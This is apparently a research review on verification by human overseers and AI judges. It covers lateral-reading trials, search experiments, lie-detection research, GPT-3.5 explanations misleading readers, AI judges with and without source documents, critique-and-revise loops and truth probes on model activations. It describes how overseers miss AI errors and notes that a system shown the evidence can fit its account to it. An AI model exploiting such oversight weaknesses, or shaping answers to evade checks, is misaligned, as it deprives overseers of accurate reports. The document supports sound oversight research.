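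On average, the fact-checkers took 51 seconds to connect the site to the Institute, the historians 3 minutes 40 seconds, and the students 5 minutes 18 seconds. Six of the historians and four-fifths of the students made the connection only after five minutes had passed and the researchers had told them to find out who was behind the site.

### Who paid for a lawsuit

In the third task, participants read a short news story about nine California school students who had sued the state over job protections for teachers. The researchers told them the legal bill exceeded a million dollars and asked who had paid it. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

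This time the students were the fastest and the fact-checkers the slowest. One student found Welch's name in 34 seconds on a website created by a teachers' union, and accepted it without comment. Checker D, a fact-checker, took 50 seconds. She spent nearly 20 of them reading the extracts on the results page before clicking anything, a habit that Wineburg and McGrew call *click restraint*. She skipped the sites run by Welch's organisation and by the union, and opened Wikipedia and several news stories. She found Welch's name on Wikipedia and confirmed it in the *Washington Post*.

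Both answers were correct, but the scoring guide gave one point for naming Welch from a single questionable source and four for confirming his role with a reputable source and at least one other. The scores measure how well an answer was supported, and the gap between the groups would have been smaller if the researchers had counted only right and wrong answers. The paper gives the same statistic for the overall difference between the groups on this task as for the College's website, probably because of a copying error, since the scores overlap much more on this task. Fact-checkers and students differed significantly when compared separately (p = 0.016).

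One historian failed because he chose the wrong document. He followed a link from Wikipedia to the original court filing and read it for nearly three minutes, but it never mentioned Welch. Historians learn to go to primary sources, and the filing would have been a good start for a history of the case. An external check can fail this way even when the source is genuine and the reader is careful.

### How much the comparison shows

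Everyone was free to search, so the study compares people's habits and skills. It cannot show how much worse the fact-checkers would have done without internet access. The historians who stayed on the page are a poor guide to this, since they may have stayed because the text had already satisfied them. An overseer who knows that they can't look anything up might read more suspiciously.

The fact-checkers' advantage also came partly from background knowledge, which would have helped them even without a search engine. They knew which news sites lean left or right, that nonprofit status proves little, and that companies manipulate search rankings. They work with political websites every day, while most historians research in archives of printed documents.

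Ten people per professional group is a small sample. Wineburg's better argument for it was that the researchers wanted to find out what skilled people do so that others could learn it. In Stanford University's *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility*, he called the participants "the opposite of a random sample". He also told Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, that the sample was suitable because the United States has relatively few full-time fact-checkers and historians. This argument is weak, because coming from a small group does not make ten people much more representative. The fact-checkers' lead over the historians on the first two tasks is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003 on both the College's site and minimumwage.com). But the study does not show how the average historian would do, or how either group would do on other websites.

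The choice of websites matters more, because it makes the study much better at measuring how often people trust unreliable sites than how often they reject reliable ones. The researchers considered only one of the three sites, the Academy's, trustworthy, so someone who distrusted every unfamiliar website would have been right about the other two. The fact-checkers did accept the Academy's site, but a single large, well-known organisation is little evidence of how often they would wrongly reject a small, honest one.

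### The College's objection

The College published a reply in November 2017, *Commentary on a Stanford University Study*. Its main author, Den Trumbull, had also written the article on bullying. He argued that the fact-checkers were "opinion checkers" who had judged the College by its reputation among hostile groups and ignored what the article said. He thought the students and historians had done the real checking, because they had read the text and its references. He also accused Wineburg and McGrew of bias against the College.

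Trumbull had an obvious interest in the outcome, but part of his objection is correct. The scoring guide treated the Academy's greater reliability as a fact, and participants who disagreed lost points. The study also did not test whether individual statements in the College's article were true. An organisation with an agenda can publish accurate statements, so minimumwage.com's claims about Danish wages and prices could be accurate too.

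The objection fails because participants had to judge how far to trust each site as a source on bullying, and an organisation's record is good evidence about that. Francis Collins, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health, had complained that the College took passages from his book out of context, and a reader who knew this would have reason to doubt its other summaries of research. *The Genetic Fallacy* (Read the Sequences) gives a similar case, in which people who can't evaluate a chess computer's move can still sensibly trust it because of how the computer chooses its moves. The historians and students had not really checked the facts either, since they mostly noted that references existed. The minimum wage task is also less open to Trumbull's complaint, because who owned the website was not a matter of opinion.

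### Later studies

Students in two later studies also seldom looked beyond the page. In *Educating for Misunderstanding*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2020) told 263 students at a large state university to use any online resources. Ninety-five per cent never found the public relations firm behind a website that claimed to sponsor "nonpartisan research", and over two-thirds never realised that a news story was satire. In *Measuring what matters*, 109 ninth-graders judged a website that denies human responsibility for climate change. Before any lessons on judging websites, only eight of their answers showed an attempt to look up who was behind it.

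Some of the ninth-graders who searched after the lessons still came to the wrong conclusion. They discovered that companies such as Exxon Mobil funded the group and took this as a sign that it was credible. In a case study by Pytash and a colleague, looking up sources made three high-school seniors more sceptical, but they lacked good search strategies. Wineburg himself told Education Week (2021) that lateral reading "isn't a cure-all".

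None of these studies tested fact-checkers or historians again, so the evidence that students rarely check is much stronger than the evidence that professional fact-checkers reliably succeed. Members of Wineburg's research group ran the two larger studies.

### From websites to AI answers

Almost the same misleading cues appear in AI answers. In *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, Wineburg and Ziv (2024) describe asking a chatbot about the Battle of Lexington, which began the American Revolution. It answered that an unknown British soldier had fired first and that two or three British soldiers had died. Nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldier was killed. Teachers often advise students to be careful when something "sounds fishy", but neither error would sound wrong to a student still learning the history.

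Citations in AI answers can also impress people who do not open them. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI chatbot users, one of whom said that a link makes it seem as if the AI "did research to formulate this answer". The historians had drawn much the same conclusion from the College's reference list. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that source icons and confidence labels slightly affected how people saw a chatbot's answer, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. In a survey of 1,000 chatbot users, 14 said they always verified answers and 39 said they never did. The rest sometimes checked, most often by searching online or looking at the chatbot's sources.

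Taking bearings is less useful with AI answers. A reader who discovers that a lobbying firm runs a website has learned something about every page on it. But an AI model produces true and false statements in the same style, often in the same paragraph. A student who looked up the chatbot's developer would learn roughly how often it makes mistakes, but not that it was wrong about the dead at Lexington. To find that out, the student would have to split the answer into separate claims and look up each one.

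This makes the lawsuit task the closest of the three to checking an AI's claims, and the fact-checkers saved no time on it. They took an average of just over two minutes to find one person's name. At that rate, an answer with thirty claims of similar difficulty would take over an hour to check, whereas Checker A had dismissed an entire website in two minutes.

How much of the SIFT method, a popular way of teaching lateral reading, applies to an AI answer depends on whether the answer cites sources. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) lists the method's steps as stopping, investigating the source, finding better coverage and tracing claims to their original context. If the answer has no citations, investigating the source achieves little, but a reader can still look for better coverage of each claim. If it cites a web page, all four steps apply to that page. The reader also needs to confirm that the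 page exists and supports the claim, since AI systems sometimes invent references.

An AI system can help with the first stage of a search. The educator Mike Caulfield has students use a language model to get a general picture of a topic, which he compares to taking bearings. In *Teaching Critical Reasoning with AI*, he recommends that they then use a search engine for finer details, on which he considers the model less dependable.

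## Experiments on people who search, are taught to search, or have only the text

The fact-checkers who judged websites better than historians and students also already knew more about lobby groups, newspapers and search engines, so their results don't show how much searching itself helps. To measure that, researchers have to change what people do. Some have taught people to search and then tested them. Others have told people to search without teaching them how, or have shown them only a claim.

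### Teaching people to leave the page

The Digital Polarization Initiative, a joint programme of American state colleges and universities, teaches students to check websites as fact-checkers do. In *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021) tested its lessons on 230 first-year students at a large public university. Each of four instructors taught the lessons to at least one class and the ordinary civics course to at least one other. The lessons took six class sessions, with three online assignments for practice. Students learned much the same search steps as those in the SIFT method.

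Before and after the lessons, students judged four pieces of online content, such as a photograph said to show flowers deformed by radiation from the Fukushima nuclear plant. Some were reliable, including a news story about a school district that had armed its students with rocks. Students rated how much they trusted each item and explained why. An answer earned 1 point if it only described the content, 3 if the student searched elsewhere but reached the wrong conclusion, and 4 if the student searched elsewhere and judged correctly.

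Both groups averaged about 1.2 points before the lessons. Afterwards, the students who took them averaged 2.22 and the others 1.15, a gap of about one and a half standard deviations. Of the students who took the lessons, 61% earned full marks at least once, but on average they did so on only about one problem in four.

The gap is large partly because the scoring rewarded searching itself. A student who correctly rejected a fake by reading it closely could earn at most 2 points, while one who searched and got the answer wrong earned 3. The scores are therefore better evidence that students did what the lessons taught than that they became much better at recognizing reliable content.

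Students' accounts of their habits did not reliably match what they did. Before the lessons, they reported using other sources between "sometimes" and "often", but hardly any did so in the test. After the lessons, those who had searched successfully reported no more searching than classmates who had not. A developer who asks human overseers how carefully they check may therefore learn very little.

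*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger trial in the high schools of one urban district. Teachers gave six lessons over three months to 271 students in a compulsory government course, while 228 others took the course as usual. In one test item, students judged a climate website funded by fossil-fuel companies. In another, they had to recognise that they had too little information to judge an unattributed photograph. The students who took the lessons improved significantly more than the others. According to Andrews (2022), in Stanford's *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, the taught students' scores doubled but still reached only half the available points.

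One of the lessons shows how close reading can lead people to distrust a reliable source or trust an unreliable one. The teacher lists reasons to distrust againstmalaria.com: the address ends in .com, the design is plain, the text is simplistic and the site keeps asking for money. Students then search and find that the Against Malaria Foundation is a respected charity that GiveWell, an independent evaluator, rates as highly cost-effective. They also see a post by a doctor with over 280,000 followers, which gives a specific fact and a link. A search reveals that US regulators had warned him three times about illegal health claims. Wineburg and colleagues chose both examples to make a point, so the examples are not evidence of how often appearances mislead.

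Many students have been taught to judge online information by reading it closely instead of searching other sources. *Preparing College Students for a Digital Age* examined the advice that a random sample of 50 universities gave on judging such information, and nearly all of them recommended close reading. Overseers who were never taught to search may therefore have been taught to trust the page.

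In *Judging a text by its author*, Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) combined 64 controlled studies of lessons on judging sources, with 17,120 participants. They measured effects by Hedges' *g*, the gap between the taught and untaught groups in standard deviations. The average effect was 0.42 for all lessons and 0.55 for lateral reading. Across all lessons, the effect was larger on how people searched (0.51) than on how well they judged credibility (0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.29 means that the average person who took the lessons does better than about 61% of those who did not. Results varied widely. Fendt and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study of lateral reading could range from a modest harm (−0.34) to a very large benefit (1.44).

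Short lessons may not have lasting effects. Nygren and Efimova (2025), in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, tested 459 Swedish students three months after some had spent a single lesson practising fact-checking or playing a game about misinformation. Neither activity had significantly improved their judgment of news, and the fact-checking group did not report using digital checking tools more often. The researchers had planned for about 1,000 students, so they could have missed a small effect. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports a trial with 2,666 German adults, some of whom learned to look up news outlets and some to search for specific claims. Both groups became slightly better at telling reliable from unreliable material, although some of the gains were not distinguishable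 from zero. Two weeks later the control group had improved too, and the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the trained and control groups.

### When searching makes people believe false news

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments for *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, testing the advice to "look it up", which usually comes without training in how to search. In the first, 3,006 Americans judged popular news articles within 48 hours of publication, and the researchers encouraged a random half of them to search online first. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the correct one. People encouraged to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19%.

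In the next three experiments, people rated an article, searched, and rated it again. The second experiment used fresh articles, the third used the same articles three to six months later, and the fourth used articles about COVID-19. The fifth went back to comparing separate groups and recorded what people saw when they searched. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of people who rated an article true.

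| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles, low-quality outlets | True articles, mainstream outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fresh articles | +5.7 | +10.5 | +4.5 |
| 2. Fresh articles, rated twice | +7.1 | +8.1 | No clear change |
| 3. Articles months old, rated twice | +6.6 | +11.5 | No clear change |
| 4. COVID-19 articles, rated twice | +6.7 | +8.5 | No clear change |
| 5. Fresh articles, searches recorded | +10.7 | +23 | +9.1 |

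Searching mostly made people more willing to believe what they read, whether or not it was true. In the fifth experiment, belief in true articles of all kinds rose by 15 points and belief in false ones by 10.7. If "could not determine" counts as a rejection, balanced accuracy rose by only about 2 points. In the second experiment, belief in true articles rose by 2.1 points and belief in false ones by 7.1, so balanced accuracy fell by 2.5.

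Whether this tradeoff is bad depends on what the overseer is checking. People online encounter far more true news than false. If the effects from the first experiment applied to 900 true articles and 100 false ones, searching would lead a reader to accept about 65 more true articles and 6 more false ones. That may suit someone reading the news, but not an overseer for whom accepting one falsehood could do more harm than wrongly rejecting ten truths.

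In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated an article as false or misleading switched to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it switched to "false or misleading".

Aslett and colleagues blame *data voids*, topics on which a search engine returns few reliable pages. Low-quality outlets often reuse one another's stories, so a search for a false story can turn up several pages that seem to confirm it. This agreement is poor evidence by Goldman's test, because the outlets would have copied the story whether or not it was true.

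To see whether people had fallen into data voids, the researchers recorded the first ten Google results with a browser extension. They rated the news sites in those results using reliability scores from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% for a true article. People whose results included at least 10% unreliable sites were more likely to believe the false article than people who had not been asked to search, but those who saw only very reliable sites were not.

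The words people typed made a large difference. About 9% of searches consisted of the article's exact headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of this gap arose because the headline led straight back to the original article, but after the researchers excluded that article, the figures were still 57% and 18%. One false story warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while searches that included "famine" without "engineered" never did. Reliable outlets had little reason to use the phrase, so searching for it mainly turned up other sites that used it.

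People chose their own search terms, so those who saw bad results may have differed from the others in ways that also affected what they believed. Bad results also cannot be the whole problem, because people who saw only very reliable sites were neither more nor less likely to believe a false article than people who had not searched.

The experiments have other weaknesses. The fact-checkers often disagreed with one another (their kappa score was only 0.42), so some "false" articles were debatable. When Aslett and colleagues reanalysed four of the experiments using only articles whose verdict could not have been altered by a single changed vote, the effect was in the same direction but lost statistical significance in two of them. In the experiments where people rated an article twice, some may have changed their answer because they had thought about it for longer. The first and fifth experiments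 avoided this problem by comparing separate groups, and they showed the same effect.

Searching can also make people trust misleading content less. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after searching the internet, and their average rating of the videos' content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. These viewers already doubted the videos before they searched. Plenty of reliable material about the pandemic also existed, but that alone doesn't explain why the result differs from that of Aslett and colleagues' fourth experiment, which was also about the pandemic.

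### Searching for the story and searching for its source

The teaching trials and the search experiments tested different things, though their results seem to conflict on whether people should look things up. Aslett and colleagues briefly encouraged people to search, while the school and college lessons taught people what to search for and which results to ignore. People with less digital literacy were more likely to paste the headline into their search, which suggests that lessons could prevent some of the harm. The German trial comes closest to a direct test, because one of its groups learned to search for specific claims, and the researchers found no sign that this backfired.

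The main difference may be whether people look up a story or its publisher. A few hours after an invented story appears, there may be no reliable page about it, and most false stories are never fact-checked. But the outlet may have published false stories for years, and its reputation is easy to find. Lateral reading starts with the outlet, so it can work even in a data void.

When an AI answer cites no web page, an overseer can only search for the claim itself, which is closer to what people did in the experiments where searching backfired. An overseer who pastes the AI's sentence into a search engine may also carry its mistake into the search, as people did with "engineered famine". Searching for "Harlow Street library opening date" is safer than searching for "Harlow Street library opened in 1962".

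These results do not prove that good lessons would have reversed Aslett and colleagues' findings. The teaching trials mostly measured how students searched and how far they trusted websites, while the search experiments measured whether people believed an article's central claim. Students may search better in a test without forming more accurate beliefs, as the smaller effect on credibility judgments in Fendt and colleagues' meta-analysis suggests.

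### Checking an AI system's explanation

An overseer who lacks the time to read sources can ask an AI system to read them and explain what they say. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared reading sources with reading an explanation from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Eighty people recruited online each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a collection that people had written, using Wikipedia, to be as misleading as possible. One group saw only the claims, a second also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw GPT-3.5's verdict with a short explanation based on those passages.

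People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The passages raised this to 73% and the explanations to 74%. Reading an explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. But GPT-3.5's verdicts were right on only 78% of the claims, and people's results differed greatly depending on whether the verdict was right.

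| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than those who had only the claim. Overall, people who read explanations scored about four points below the 78% they would have scored by accepting every GPT-3.5 verdict. They caught 35% of the model's errors and rejected 13% of its correct verdicts, for a balanced accuracy of 0.61.

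Adding the passages to the explanation increased the share of errors people caught to 43%, though the difference could be due to chance. People took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than with the passages alone. Having GPT-3.5 argue both sides, much like a one-round debate, reduced the harm from its mistakes. But people then had to decide which side was right, and they did worse on the claims that GPT-3.5 would have judged correctly. In support of the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers, GPT-3.5 simply asserted that he did, and some readers believed it.

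The errors people caught in the explanations were often visible in the text. In about 41% of the cases where people correctly decided against a wrong explanation, they relied on a contradiction within it. For example, one claim was that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called this false but explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and been buried in the Bronx. One reader noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. If GPT-3.5 had invented details consistent with its wrong verdict, there would have been no contradiction for that reader to notice.

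Later experiments with better models found similar behaviour. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people answers from a language model, with or without explanations and sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Developers are likely to remove such inconsistencies as models improve, which would leave people with fewer signs that an answer is wrong.

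Training doctors to evaluate AI output does not fully protect them from its errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which included evaluating its output critically. Half received sound advice from ChatGPT, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The doctors who received sound advice scored 85% on average, and the others scored 73%. Both groups could also consult their usual medical references, so access to reliable sources was not enough to prevent the errors from affecting their diagnoses.

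If an overseer catches the same share of errors and rejects the same share of correct answers, fewer of their rejections will be justified as the AI system becomes more accurate. Suppose an AI system is right on 980 of 1,000 claims, and an overseer still catches 35% of its errors and rejects 13% of its correct answers. The overseer would catch 7 of the 20 errors and reject 127 correct answers, so only about one rejection in twenty would be justified. In practice, people would probably trust such a system more and reject fewer answers, but they might also catch fewer errors.

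### Judging honesty from what somebody says

Psychologists have studied text-only judgment for much longer by asking people to spot lies. In a typical experiment, volunteers tell the truth or lie about something such as their opinions, and judges who know nothing else about them decide whether each one is lying. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined results from more than 24,000 judges, who were right 54% of the time on average. The judges correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. People whose jobs involved detecting lies did no better than others.

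Verdicts this weak barely change what an overseer should believe. If 80% of statements are true, and judges accept 61% of the true ones and 53% of the lies, a statement they accept has an 82% chance of being true, and one they reject has a 77% chance.

In everyday life, people usually seem to confirm that they were lied to through information from outside the conversation. Park, Levine and colleagues (2002), in *How People Really Detect Lies*, asked 202 students to recall a lie they had discovered. Most had learned the truth from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often well after the lie. Only about 2% had relied entirely on what the liar said and did at the time. The survey probably understates how often people correctly suspect a lie from somebody's manner, because a suspicion that was never confirmed wouldn't be recalled as a discovered lie.

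Context also helps in controlled experiments. In *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy*, Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010) gave some judges background information about the situation a speaker was describing. For example, someone who knows that almost nobody can answer a quiz's questions has reason to doubt a contestant who attributes a perfect score to general knowledge. Judges given such information were right 75% of the time on average, compared with 57% for judges without it. Once they had the information, they could apply it without looking anything up, much as an expert overseer uses background knowledge in an internal check.

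People can judge claims more accurately when they are taught how to use the evidence they have. In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues, 2006), 82 police trainees each questioned a student who might have stolen a wallet. All the trainees knew the evidence, but only half had been taught to hold it back, ask for a full account and then check that account against the evidence. Those taught this method judged guilt or innocence correctly 85% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. An overseer who shows an AI system the relevant document before asking what happened makes the same mistake as the trainees who weren't taught the method, because the system can then fit its account to the document.

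Critics object that laboratory lies are too trivial to show how well people detect serious ones. Volunteers risk little if they are caught, and judges often watch a short recording and cannot ask questions. Mann, Vrij and Bull (2004), in *Detecting True Lies*, showed 99 British police officers recordings of real suspects whose truthfulness the researchers could establish from other evidence. The officers were right about 65% of the time. That is better than 54%, but the officers' experience with similar suspects may explain the improvement as much as the higher stakes do. An overseer with the same accuracy would still misjudge about one statement in three.

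A bigger difficulty in applying this research to AI systems is that a false statement need not be a lie. A person who lies may show the strain of hiding the truth, but a language model that gives the wrong opening date for a library may have no correct date to hide. People who learn to read signs of dishonesty could therefore miss ordinary mistakes, which are the errors a document can most easily expose.

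### What better preparation or more overseers would add

Some training helps people judge a claim from the text alone. In *Conditioning Public Opinion Perceptions by "Survey Methods 101"*, untrained people rated opinion polls with good and bad methods as equally credible, while people given any of three kinds of training rated the better polls higher. With the most effective training, the ratings differed by over 12% of the credibility scale's range. A trained reader can use details that an untrained reader would skip, such as how a pollster chose its sample, but still has to trust that the pollster described its methods honestly.

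Developers could also ask many untrained people and take a majority vote, which works well if their errors are independent. Si and colleagues' results suggest that it would work badly for people who have all read the same AI explanation. Suppose 25 people vote on each claim, and each is right as often as the average participant in the experiment. When GPT-3.5 was right, 87% of individual judgments were correct, so the majority would almost always be correct. When it was wrong, only 35% were, so the majority would be correct about 6% of the time. The panel would nearly always repeat GPT-3.5's verdict, and would be right on about 79% of claims, almost exactly as often as GPT-3.5 itself.

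A panel that read the Wikipedia passages instead would be right on about 92% of claims by the same calculation. That figure is too high, because the calculation treats all the claims in each group as equally hard, and the passages lacked some of the necessary evidence for nearly a fifth of the claims. But people reading the passages made more varied mistakes, which a vote can cancel out. A misleading explanation pushes most of its readers towards the same wrong answer, and adding more readers makes that answer more likely to win the vote.

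## AI judges tested with and without source material or web search

Researchers can give the same AI judge the same claim with and without the source and compare the verdicts, because a language model starts each run with no memory of the last one. A person who has already judged a claim can't judge it afresh after reading the source, because they remember their first answer.

### The same judge with the source hidden or shown

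Kumar and colleagues, whose judge approved the faulty reply about building costs until it saw the retrieved passages, compared judges with and without source material on seven public datasets. In the simplest test, three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) read 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a particular document. Each judge read each claim once alone and once with its document. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

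Using a more expensive judge made almost no difference, although Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The worst score with the document was far above the best score without it. Three models are too few to show that no judge could do better from the claim alone. Still, the result matches the prediction of the indistinguishability argument for cases where the missing fact is in neither the claim nor the judge's memory.

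Part of the gap arises because the labels record whether the document supports a claim. A true claim can lack that support, so even a judge that knew every fact would lose points without the document. The results therefore apply more to an overseer checking whether a summary is faithful to a report than to one checking whether a claim is true.

Much of the loss was false alarms. On the 1,100 claims, the judge wrongly rejected 43% of supported claims without the document and 15% with it. The same thing happened with 632 sentences from news summaries, about half of them wrong. The table shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash did on these sentences given different material. The reference was another summary of the same article, written by a person.

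| What the judge saw | Wrong sentences caught | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Summary and article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Summary and reference | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Summary, article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Without the article, the judge caught 93% of the errors because it flagged most sentences, including 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it caught slightly fewer errors (84%) but flagged far fewer correct sentences (31%). If 100 of 1,000 sentences were wrong, about one in nine of its flags would be justified without the article, and nearly one in four with it.

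A judge that objects to everything can also make the source look less useful than it is. In another test, Kumar and colleagues scored a judge in two ways on AI answers containing 562 marked errors. When a small language model decided whether a complaint identified the error, access to the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%. When any complaint that quoted the faulty words counted, the share was 95% without the source and 92% with it. A judge can raise its score under the second method by quoting a lot of text. In a related test, judges without the source flagged between 73% and 80% of the text in answers that had no errors.

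The researchers also tried to improve the judge without giving it the source, by adding a program that looked for contradictions within each answer. False alarms fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but the share of errors found fell from 65% to 30%. Most of the errors contradicted the source but not the rest of the answer, so the program could not find them.

How much the source helps depends on where the evidence of an error is. Before scoring the results, Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 types of error by how much of that evidence was in the text itself. For types where it was all outside the text, seeing the source raised the share of errors found by 21 percentage points on average. For types where it was all in the text, such as grammatical mistakes, seeing the source lowered the share by 10 points. Much of that drop came from translations out of English, where the original may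 have drawn the judge's attention from the wording to the meaning. Overseers who want to catch both kinds of error may do better to add a separate check of the text alone.

### Documents that make a judge worse

The table of news summaries also shows that a true and relevant document can mislead a judge. Adding a correct reference summary to the article raised false alarms from 31% to 70%. Two good summaries of one article usually pick out different facts, and the judge seems to have treated facts missing from the reference as errors, even when the article confirmed them. This may be because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in a long one.

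A reference answer helps a judge when only one answer is acceptable. On factual questions, a judge given the correct answer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for a judge given the background passage and 0.645 for one given neither. Developers often keep reference answers for testing. These results suggest showing them to a judge for questions like "In which year did the library open?" but not for requests like "Summarise the library's annual report".

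Kumar and colleagues found that giving the judge an unrelated document was worse than giving it none. When the judge received the source for a different answer, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The judge also caught more errors, but only because some of its extra complaints happened to match real ones. If an overseer's search tool returns the wrong page, the judge could therefore seem more vigilant when it is mostly raising more objections.

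The judge flagged 20% of correct answers to factual questions when it saw only the answer, but 54% when it also saw the question. The question gave no evidence about whether the answer was right. Kumar and colleagues suspect that seeing the question led the judge to recall its own answer and reject any that differed. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording, so this explanation remains a guess.

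The judge needed only a small part of the right source to catch most errors. Given only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it caught 90.8% of errors, compared with 92.7% when given the whole text, although false alarms rose slightly. Long sources can be hard for a judge to use. On summaries of long documents, seeing the full document raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Asking the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint reduced false alarms by about a seventh and hardly affected the number of errors found.

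### What happens when a system acts on the judge's verdicts

False alarms do more harm when another system acts on them. In a common arrangement, one model writes a draft, a second criticises it and the first revises it. To test what happens when the critic lacks information, Kumar and colleagues had two small models write 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a compulsory keyword. Gemini 2.5 Flash criticised each response, the original model revised it, and the program counted how many of 1,664 requirements were met before and after.

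Feedback from a judge that had seen only the responses lowered the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the models to revise without feedback, the share rose to 87%. They repeated the experiment with factual questions, where the judge lacked only the background passage, and with arithmetic problems, where it saw the worked solution but not the problem.

| | Requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
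|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Feedback from a judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Feedback from a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Exact report from the checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The models fixed almost as many unmet requirements with the uninformed criticism (90) as when told only to revise (98). But the criticism led them to break 331 requirements that they had already met, compared with 56 without it. In 185 of those 331 cases, the judge had complained about the requirement that the response was meeting. The other 146 were side effects of edits aimed at something else. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell with each round, from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

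A judge that has not seen the task is an extreme case, since most developers would at least show it the user's request. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test in which the judge saw the request with the requirements removed, as if a developer had put them in separate instructions. Its feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points. The factual questions are also closer to ordinary practice, but on those the uninformed judge did about as badly as an instruction to revise with no feedback (73% and 74%), so its criticism may not have caused the damage. On arithmetic, the instruction alone was by far the worst option. A model told to revise can reread its instructions for a missed requirement, but it has nothing new to check a finished sum against, and it may change a correct answer because the instruction to revise implies an error.

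Feedback from a judge that had seen the material did not always help. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, this informed feedback slightly lowered the arithmetic score. With Claude Haiku 4.5, informed feedback improved results on all three tasks, and uninformed feedback worsened them.

These results need some caution because Kumar and colleagues work at a company, Hosho, and no person checked the automated scoring. To their credit, they wrote down numerical predictions before most of the experiments and reported all the failures. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot yet confirm when they wrote them. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met their target and 50 went in the expected direction. Most of the failed predictions were about how large an effect would be or what would explain it. The broad finding, that hiding the source hurts the judge, held across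 judges and datasets.

### How to read truth from a model's memory

An AI judge without a source still has its memory, which matters more for judging whether a claim is true than whether it matches a document. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared 18 ways of using that memory on nine datasets of short claims. They used three small models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters each (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned).

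The simplest method is to ask the model whether a claim is true. The researchers showed a model ten worked examples, then had it give a sentence or two of reasoning and finish with "TRUE" or "FALSE". Another method measures how probable the model finds the wording of the claim. A model trained on many texts that place the Eiffel Tower in Paris will assign a higher probability to "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" than to "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". This method can give wrong answers because false claims can have familiar wording and true claims can have unusual wording.

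An *activation probe* ignores what the model writes. As a language model reads a claim, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers collect the activations for many claims that somebody has labelled true or false, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The best probe in the comparison, which Vazhentsev and colleagues designed and named INTRA, works in three steps:

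1. Within each layer, it takes a weighted average of the activations for all the claim's tokens. This gives one list of numbers, **h**, for the layer. The probe learns in training which tokens deserve more weight.
2. It estimates the probability that the claim is true as *p* = σ(**w** · **h**). Here **w** is a list of learned weights, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
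3. It combines the estimates from the middle layers into a single score.

Probes work best on the middle layers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, a probe using layers 11 to 22 had an average AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.653 for the earliest layers and 0.680 for the last.

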